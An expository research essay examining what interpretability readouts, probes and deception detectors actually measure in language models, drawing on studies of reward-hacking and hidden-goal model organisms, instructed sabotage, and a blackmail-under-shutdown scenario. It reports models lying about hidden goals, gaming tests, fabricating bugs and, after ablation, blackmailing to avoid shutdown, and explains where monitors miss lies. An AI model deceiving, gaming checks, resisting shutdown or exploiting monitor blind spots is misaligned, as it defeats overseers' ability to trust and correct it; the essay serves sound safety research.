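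Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they reset the activations along the decoded direction to their values in the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

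A constant bias of this kind could explain why "reward" appears in a multiplication problem. It explains the reward-hacking model less easily, because the deception words appeared only on coding prompts. A link between *coding* and fraud could explain that, and the model could easily have learned such a link from the synthetic documents. The peak at "I" is some evidence for a self-description, but a forced "I" is an unusual way to begin a coding answer, and the evidence doesn't rule out either explanation.

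A better control could separate a disposition from a learned association. The reward-hacking baseline was not trained on the documents, so it differs from the other checkpoints in the subject matter of its training as well as in disposition. Researchers could train another model on documents that describe the same hacks as something *other* systems do. If "fake" and "secretly" still appeared at "I", the association would be enough to explain them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* shows why such controls matter. It trained a control for every model with a hidden behaviour, using the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two apparent detections reflected the fine-tuning and not the hidden behaviour.

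### Equal behaviour, unequal traces

Even when a trace comes from a disposition, the strength of the trace is a poor measure of how strong the disposition is. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that, for a given quirk, the models showed it about equally often. The visibility of the quirk still varied widely with the Jacobian lens and three other detection methods. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal later training, which is closer to how real flaws arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards.

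Minder and colleagues similarly found that adding even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts considerably weakened the traces, and that broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or none. Results from narrowly trained model organisms may therefore make detection look easier than it would be for a tendency that a commercial model acquired during varied training.

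The readout may also show what triggers a tendency without showing the tendency. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compared two models with a planted racial bias, using a medical question on which both chose the biased answer. In one model, the lens showed the patient's ethnicity along with "minimal" and "minimizing", words that point to the bias towards conservative treatment. In the other, it showed only the ethnicity, which was already in the question.

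A signal that reflects what the model is about to do should be stronger on the prompts where the model goes on to do it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested this with a model that outputs a particular marker on some prompts. With Anthropic's word list, applied at the start of the reply, the Jacobian lens predicted the marker with a median AUROC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, barely better than chance. A longer list reached 0.717, but still did little better than chance on one of the four sets. A signal that is the same for every prompt would fail this test even if it accurately reflected the model's training.

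### When the readings move and the answers do not

Readings can also be averaged over many prompts, which makes them less suitable for judging one reply but better for measuring a disposition. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared such readings with behaviour as the share of harmful training data increased. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers, or dose, ranged from 0%, where all the answers were correct, to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same.

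Kaplan measured behaviour with 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. "Self-interest drift" is the change, compared with the 0% fine-tune, in the percentage of answers in which the model declined to take more than it needed.

The internal readings used a method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each trait, such as power-seeking, they write five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combine each with 30 questions. They record the activation at the last token before the reply and subtract the average under the discouraging prompts from the average under the encouraging ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the trait's direction $d$. The reading for a fine-tuned model is $\bar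 h \cdot d$, where $\bar h$ is its average activation on 115 neutral prompts. It measures how far the model's usual state has moved towards its state when told to seek power. Kaplan took these readings with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off and expressed them as a percentage of the shift between the 0% and 100% fine-tunes:

| Harmful share | Power-seeking reading | Drift, reasoning off (points) | Drift, reasoning on (points) |
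|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

The internal reading starts to shift at 25% harmful, but with reasoning on, behaviour doesn't detectably change until 90%. The shift at 25% is uncertain, because two fine-tunes on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. The pattern is clear from 50%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful percentage rose, and at 75% both the internal reading and the drift in answers had covered 71% of their full range.

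The harmful training gave the model a disposition to answer badly when it answers directly. Reasoning first usually stopped that disposition from showing, much as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. With 75% harmful training data, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to reduce the drift somewhat, though that result is less certain. One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning allows the model's earlier safety training to take effect again.

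Kaplan says that the readings measure the learned disposition and should be read "not as a prediction of what a reasoning model will say". Kaplan also checked the end of the written reasoning behind the answers. In the 75% fine-tune, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases, about as often as in the 0% fine-tune. This check is rough, because Kaplan had validated the automatic scorer only on answers, but it gives no support to the idea that the model was secretly pursuing power while giving good answers. The power-seeking reading should not be taken as a sign of that either.

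Harmless training also moves the readings. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, yet it did not make the model more self-interested. An auditor who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original could have raised a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues also found that, in two of their four main models, training on ordinary maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. The distance moved wasn't a reliable guide to misalignment either. Two fine-tunes of Llama moved about equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Even so, a monitor using all seven traits together missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones, so the readings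 can be useful once researchers have calibrated them on fine-tunes whose behaviour they have measured.

### Training only what a model would say if interrupted

None of the experiments so far shows that a disposition to *say* something affects what the model does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this directly with counterfactual reflection training, which they applied to Claude Haiku 4.5:

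1. They collected ten thousand tasks, had the model work on each, and stopped it at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write an answer with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how its models should behave, in front of it.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the same answer without them.

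The training rewarded only the words of the reflection, not the work on the task. But through attention, each of those words depends on activations from earlier in the text, so training can make a good reflection more likely by changing what the model represents while it works on the task. If the model's actions also depend on those representations, its behaviour should improve even when no question follows.

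The researchers tested the model without asking it to reflect. In each of 27 long transcripts, an agent failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model then had to write a progress summary, and a grader scored its dishonesty from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. A second benchmark had 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees.

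After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens before the model had written anything. The researchers then ablated the directions for the ethics and reflection words that had increased most, in both the original and the trained model:

| Dishonesty or deception score | Original | Trained | Original, words ablated | Trained, words ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
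| Fabricated bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden deceptive aims | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training lowered the score on the fabricated bugs by 0.18, but after ablation the two models differed by only 0.03. Most of the improvement therefore depended on content that training had put into the activations. The researchers trained what the model would say if someone interrupted it, and found that this also changed what it represented and did when nobody interrupted. This connects a disposition to report with present processing more closely than a lens readout can. The ablation also provides evidence that the model uses the represented content, which the tests on the two model organisms do not. However, the original model probably contained less of the ablated content, so its unchanged score doesn't fully rule out general damage from removing 176 directions in the trained model.

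The result for hidden deceptive aims is weaker. Ablation raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the increase was unrelated to the reflection training. With the words ablated, the trained model was still 0.25 better than the original, compared with 0.33 before, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement depended on concepts outside their list of 63 words, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

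They report no similar ablation of "fake" and "secretly" in the reward-hacking model. If removing those words made it cheat less on tasks with tests, that would be good evidence that their content contributes to the cheating. It still wouldn't show that the model intends to deceive someone who asks for a credit-card checker.

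## What do deception detectors detect?

A deception detector scores a model's reply, and people tend to read a high score as meaning that the model is deceiving. That reading combines several claims, some about the current run and some about what the model would do in other runs. A high score may be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for the rest.

### The parts of a deception

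When Schwitzgebel's Joe tells a thirsty guest that he has no beer, three things are true of him:

1. He asserts that there is no beer.
2. He believes that there is.
3. He is trying to make the guest believe that there isn't.

The assertion is an event that anyone in the room can hear. The belief is dispositional, since Joe had it before the guest arrived. The aim is occurrent, because it has to guide this answer. If Joe tells everyone who wants a drink that he has none, out of habit and without thinking about the person asking, he has a tendency to mislead people, but he isn't trying to mislead this guest.

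Researchers disagree about how many of these parts a detector should target. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), leaves out the aim and defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. It also requires the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, whereas some earlier work required only a contrary belief in some context. The difference matters because a belief that a model shows only in other conversations may not be detectable in its activations during this one.

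*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sets the stricter target of detecting strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some result. This definition includes the system's aim, and the word "systematically" adds a disposition.

### What the first detectors learned

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose criteria for belief came up earlier, tested two methods for reading truth from activations. Neither method generalized to simple variations such as negated sentences.

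Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported much better results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the probe, describe how it works:

1. Take short factual statements, and put a system prompt in front of each that encourages either honesty or deception.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement, and train a linear probe on the activations at the last five tokens of what remains.
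3. To score a new reply, average the probe's output over all the reply's tokens.
4. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens rather than from each reply's average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

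The labels in this design record whether the model was instructed to deceive. The tokens used to train the probe come before the model has finished its sentence, so it may not have said anything false yet. The probe can succeed by detecting that instruction, regardless of what the model believes about the statement.

Labels in later datasets capture more of what makes a reply a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labels from the Liars' Bench collection, where a reply is a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The assertion can be read directly from the reply. The belief is inferred from the model's answers in other runs, so this part of the label is dispositional. The label doesn't measure the model's aim, which is assumed from the instruction.

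### Reflex, role or changed belief?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that without these nobody can test whether a detector finds it.

One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines just the same when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more plausible. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably doesn't represent what Alice will believe. To find out whether a reply was strategic, a researcher has to change the model's representation of what its audience believes and see whether its behaviour changes, so the evidence comes largely from runs other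 than the one that produced the reply.

Role-play can also make a reply look dishonest when the model isn't lying. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, and added stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest. But an author who writes a lying character isn't lying, and Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as fiction. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

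They ask in a footnote whether a model that *would* drop the role so easily can be said to believe the story when nobody prompts it to stop. On a dispositional account like Schwitzgebel's, its readiness to drop the role counts against the belief. But the model may not have been representing the scene as fiction at the time, and the question put to it may have introduced the idea. The two readings give different labels for the same transcript.

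A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was the rival model Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They did not have this difficulty when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen." A researcher who took Gemini's normal answer as its belief would count "I am Qwen" as a lie, although Gemini may have been sincere when it had been told it was Qwen.

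Even perfect labels might not be enough to train a probe to detect deception, because deception may have no common internal cause. A search-based chess program can often play discovered attacks without having a "discovered attack" feature, because the search finds each one separately. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way, but the example shows that a system can have a predictable tendency without any single internal state that a probe could detect.

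### Thirteen models that hide a belief

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better test cases. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to claim the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false.

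Their own 13 organisms are built from two related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They cover seven hidden behaviours, nearly all of which were trained into both models. One organism makes up citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another does badly on maths questions in English. Two hold a secret belief about the user's gender, one that the user is female and the other that the user is male. All 13 mention their behaviour in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its reply, and deny it in the reply.

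To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and collected the original model's responses under it. Another model made small edits to these responses. The researchers then trained the original model to respond in the same way without the system prompt.

They checked for the hidden beliefs in two ways. They kept only lies for which the chain of thought clearly showed the belief, which is evidence about that particular run. They also tested some organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief would matter even though no one asked about it. For example, when the organism with a "female" secret translated "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it chose the feminine "contente". The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of these tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. These tests check for the wider pattern of behaviour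 that a dispositional account of belief requires. An earlier organism from other researchers, which was supposed to believe its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time.

For comparison, the team also built Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 *prompted* lies and honest answers to trivia questions. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The team tested 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on this set.

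They compared four detectors:

- **Chain-of-thought judge**: another language model reads the reasoning and the reply, and rates its confidence that the reply is a lie.
- **Apollo probe**: the linear probe described above, with other simple classifiers also allowed.
- **Did-You-Lie probe**: a researcher asks "Did you lie in the last message?", and a probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer.
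- **Unrelated questions**: after the reply, the model answers 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, and a classifier uses the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".

On prompted lies, all four worked better on more capable models. On the trained organisms, the three that don't read the reasoning got much worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest replies that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5:

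| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because the judge reads the model's reasoning and they had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. We therefore can't infer from it how well a judge would do on beliefs that a model hasn't written down.

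The Apollo probe's two scores on trained organisms are compatible because AUROC measures only how the probe ranks replies, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, which was set using ordinary requests. A detector that flagged only 5% of lies and 1% of honest replies would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranked the rest. The probe's ranking still contained some information about which replies were lies, but the threshold no longer separated them from honest replies.

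To find out whether training caused the drop, the researchers gave the original models the gender organisms' system prompts instead of training the secret into them. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe's score recovered to 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened the signal this probe relies on.

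Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They think this is well out of reach. They still consider the weak hope plausible, which is that detectors will contribute to audits alongside other methods, even if the detectors respond to something merely correlated with lying.

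Verifying what a model believes is a form of lie detection, so tests like these can include only lies that some method has already detected. The 13 model organisms are also more alike than a reader might expect from their number, since all come from one training recipe and two closely related models.

### A much larger training set

Four months later, a team at the research organisation FAR.AI reported far better results, including on AISI's own organisms. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set aside deceptive intent and trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

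- **Contextual evidence**: the conversation clearly shows the fact, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used.
- **Neutral elicitation**: the model states the fact once the researchers remove some pressure to deny it.
- **Training**: the model could not have done well on its training data without absorbing the fact.

All three kinds of evidence lead to the label "believes it", but they establish different things. With contextual evidence, the fact is in the model's input, so this is the only kind that guarantees the fact is present in the current run. Neutral elicitation shows what the model would say under other conditions, and training evidence supports a standing disposition in the weights.

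The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, labeled using contextual evidence or well-known facts. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false answer. To score a new transcript, the researchers usually add such a question, give the probe both "Yes." and "No." as answers, and take the difference between the two scores.

The probes were tested on agents that had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for this kind of sabotage, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On another benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms. On the largest Qwen model tested, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage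 began than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3 did.

These are strong results for monitoring, but they rest on labels for whether a step served the side task. The researchers had told the agents to pursue that task, so the results show that probes can detect instructed sabotage from a model's internal activations. The labels don't record whether an agent was trying to give its user a false belief at a given step.

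The tests on hidden goals are more informative about belief. Using the seven AISI organisms based on the newer Qwen model, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared false denials of an organism's own goal with true denials of goals it didn't have. One of their probes, a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, had a median AUROC of 0.94 when the organisms' reasoning was left in the transcript. AISI had reported 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The probe's architecture accounts for at least about half of the gap, and any remainder comes from other differences between the tests, such as the training data, questions and honest examples.

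A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies. With the reasoning removed and false alarms limited to 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across eight organisms, with a range of 5% to 94%. In the same test, a much simpler measure compared how likely the model was to answer "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. Its median AUROC was about the same as the probe's, 0.913 against 0.908. This simpler method measures what the model is disposed to say, so for these organisms the activations added little on average to the information in the output probabilities.

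Anthropic's Alignment Science blog mentions the hypothesis that earlier detectors failed because they were trained on lies that the model under test hadn't written. FIBS is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, since nearly all of its transcripts came from other models. Different kinds of deception may also look different inside a model, in which case a detector needs many kinds of example. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for targeting probes at particular kinds of deception. FIBS is also largely artificial, and FAR.AI has since released *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of more realistic scenarios for training and testing probes, in which agents work in several domains.

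### One set of weights, two answers

The eighth organism comes closest to separating a present state from a standing disposition. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a made-up cloud provider, and to deny doing so. It behaves like the original model with free-tier customers. The weights are the same for both groups, and only one line of the system prompt identifies which kind of customer the model is serving.

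The probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials of its goal to business customers, with a 2% false alarm rate, but only 2% of similar denials to free customers. A detector for the standing disposition should have flagged both, because the weights held the tendency throughout. The probe evidently responded to something that was present with business customers and largely absent with free ones. The difference can't be explained by the probe recognising a particular model or topic, a problem that affects other comparisons. A weaker signal remained in the denials to free customers, which scored higher than the organism's honest answers about 75% of the time.

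Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal, much as some truth probes followed the beliefs of a scholar in 1500. They therefore warn that if a model misbehaves only when a certain persona is active, a probe run at other times may find nothing.

The probe had the opposite problem with the organism that does badly at maths, whose denials it barely detected as lies (AUROC 0.63). The researchers suspected that the model wasn't treating the goal as its own in that context, so they first had it answer a maths question, which it got wrong on purpose. When they then asked about its goal, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

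The researchers conclude that the probe works once the model believes it has the goal. The result fits that explanation, but the wrong answer was now in the conversation, so the model's denial also contradicted text in its context. The researchers had trained the probe on this kind of contextual falsehood. As with a fink, the test may have created the state that the probe then detected.

The reasoning in these organisms also leaves it unclear whether they aim to mislead the user. Before denying that it invents references, one wrote that "the context strictly requires me to deny this behavior", although its prompt contained no such instruction. It had apparently learned to reason as if the deleted system prompt were still there. It may have said something it believed was false in order to follow an instruction, without itself aiming to mislead the user.

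### What does "models know" rest on?

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, puts "know" in quotation marks in the text but not in the title. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open-weight models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. For example, models reasoned about hidden tests or copied a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that the probes work well beyond their training data.

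The claim about knowledge rests on a direction in the activations. Goodfire found it by taking the difference between average activations on simple, made-up code examples. To check that the direction represented a real concept, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast, and another an AI system that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image.

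These texts are good evidence that the direction carries information about gaming a measure, not just about some quirk of the code examples. But the model isn't cheating when it reads about computer manufacturers, so the direction responds to the topic of cheating as well as to cheating by the model. Its activation during a coding task therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents its own conduct as cheating. "I am gaming this test", "tests like this are easy to game" and "the user has forbidden me to game this test" all contain the concept of gaming a test.

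Saying that a model "knows" it is hacking suggests at least that it represents its conduct as a hack, accurately and consistently. Someone could test this by comparing runs in which the model hacks with runs in which it discusses hacking and then solves the task honestly. Showing that the model *uses* this information would also require something like Harding's Use test. Whether or not the model "knows" it is hacking, an engineer can use a monitor to stop the run if the monitor's signal reliably accompanies reward hacking.

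### A blackmail that does not happen

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test much like the one with the engineer Kyle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens while the model read the emails, before it had written anything.

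The lens showed "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" at the news of the shutdown. Just before the model's turn, the top words included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The researchers ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, and the model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs.

The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues checked whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. In the middle layers, they ablated the directions for about thirty words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model then called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

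It is tempting to sum this up by saying that the model was secretly planning blackmail. The results bear on three different claims:

- **Considering**: the model represented blackmail as something it could do.
- **Intending**: the model had settled on blackmail as its course of action.
- **Being disposed under alteration**: the model would sometimes attempt blackmail if researchers removed certain directions from its activations.

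Gurnee and colleagues interpret the last readouts as the model considering coercion as a response, and the appearance of "solution" next to "threatening" gives that interpretation some support. But anyone who follows a story about an affair and a threatened employee will think of leverage, whether or not they would use it. A list of words also can't show whether the model represented "I could use this as leverage" or "this would be leverage for someone".

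These results don't show that the unaltered model intended blackmail. It made no attempts in 180 runs, so its true rate is probably below about 2%, if we treat the runs as independent. The readouts couldn't have revealed which runs would end in blackmail, because every run of the same prompt involves the same computation until the model starts to write. "Leverage" therefore has the same rank in all 30 runs of a prompt. This is also true after the ablation, so for any one prompt, the runs that ended in blackmail began from the same activations as those that didn't, and they diverged only as the model wrote.

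The 13 attempts establish the claim about alteration, but their implications for the ordinary model are less certain. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the ablation revealed a propensity that was "otherwise entirely concealed". On this view, the model's recognition of the test hid the disposition until the ablation removed that recognition. The weights stayed the same throughout, so whatever made blackmail possible was already in them.

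However, a strong enough intervention can make a model do almost anything, and that alone doesn't reveal a disposition worth worrying about. What matters is how the model would act in a real situation that it takes to be real, and ablation only approximates that condition. The ablated words also included "experiment" and a fragment of "hypothetical", so the intervention may have disturbed the model's ability to think through an action without taking it. Ablating a similar number of unrelated words would show how much of the effect was general disturbance, and more convincing scenarios would test the disposition without any ablation. The model still refused in 167 of the 180 altered runs, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

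### From a model to a reply

"Leverage" appears in every run of a prompt, whatever the model does next. A detector built on such a signal can look excellent or useless depending on what the evaluation counts. Suppose model A deceives in 10 of its 100 replies, model B never deceives, and a signal fires on all of A's replies and none of B's.

| What the evaluation counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Models classified correctly | 2 of 2 |
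| A's deceptive replies flagged | 10 of 10 |
| A's honest replies flagged | 90 of 90 |
| Share of flagged replies that are deceptive (precision) | 10 of 100, or 10% |

The signal perfectly distinguishes model A, which is deceptive, from model B, but it doesn't distinguish A's lies from A's honest replies. If an evaluation takes its deceptive examples from A and its honest ones from B, the signal flags all 10 lies and none of the honest replies, for an AUROC of 1. If both kinds of example come from A, the AUROC is 0.5. The first score is inflated because evidence that a model has a tendency to deceive is counted as evidence that the tendency is active in a particular reply. Cooney and colleagues avoid this by comparing lies and honest answers from the same model organism.

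A detector that really does respond to individual lies faces another problem when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies:

- 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the detector flags 999 of them.

The precision is therefore

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087$$

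or about 9%. More than nine out of ten flagged replies are honest. Catching every lie would barely help, since the precision would still be about 9%. Cutting the false alarms helps much more, but to make even half of the flags correct, the rate would have to fall below one honest reply in 1,000.

If half of all replies were deceptive, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. This is one reason detecting reward hacking in Goodfire's runs, at least half of which contained it, is easier than finding a rare lie in ordinary use. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge there.

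### Why an auditor might still want a tendency detector

An auditor deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it tends to lie, not which of its replies were lies. A signal that fires on every reply of a deceptive model is ideal for this, and may even be better than a detector of individual lies. Suppose she collects 10,000 replies from a model that deceives once in 1,000, and uses a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. She should expect about 109 flags. An honest model would produce about 100, and chance typically moves that number by 10 either way, so she could hardly tell the two models apart. A signal that fires on all of the deceptive model's replies and none of the honest model's would separate them after a single reply.

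Auditors also have reason not to rely on behaviour alone. FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that, without reliable detection, nobody can trust evaluations to reflect a model's true dispositions. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

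This defence succeeds, but it changes how researchers have to count errors. If the conclusion is about a model, a false alarm is an honest model that shows the signal, and thousands of replies from one organism count as a single case. Thirteen organisms from one training recipe are then a small sample. The Bird Labs result means that an auditor also has to vary the users, tasks and system prompts, because a probe that responds to what is active in the current run can miss a tendency that the audit never triggers. The auditor has to report a positive result as a reason to investigate the model rather than as proof that it lied in a given reply.
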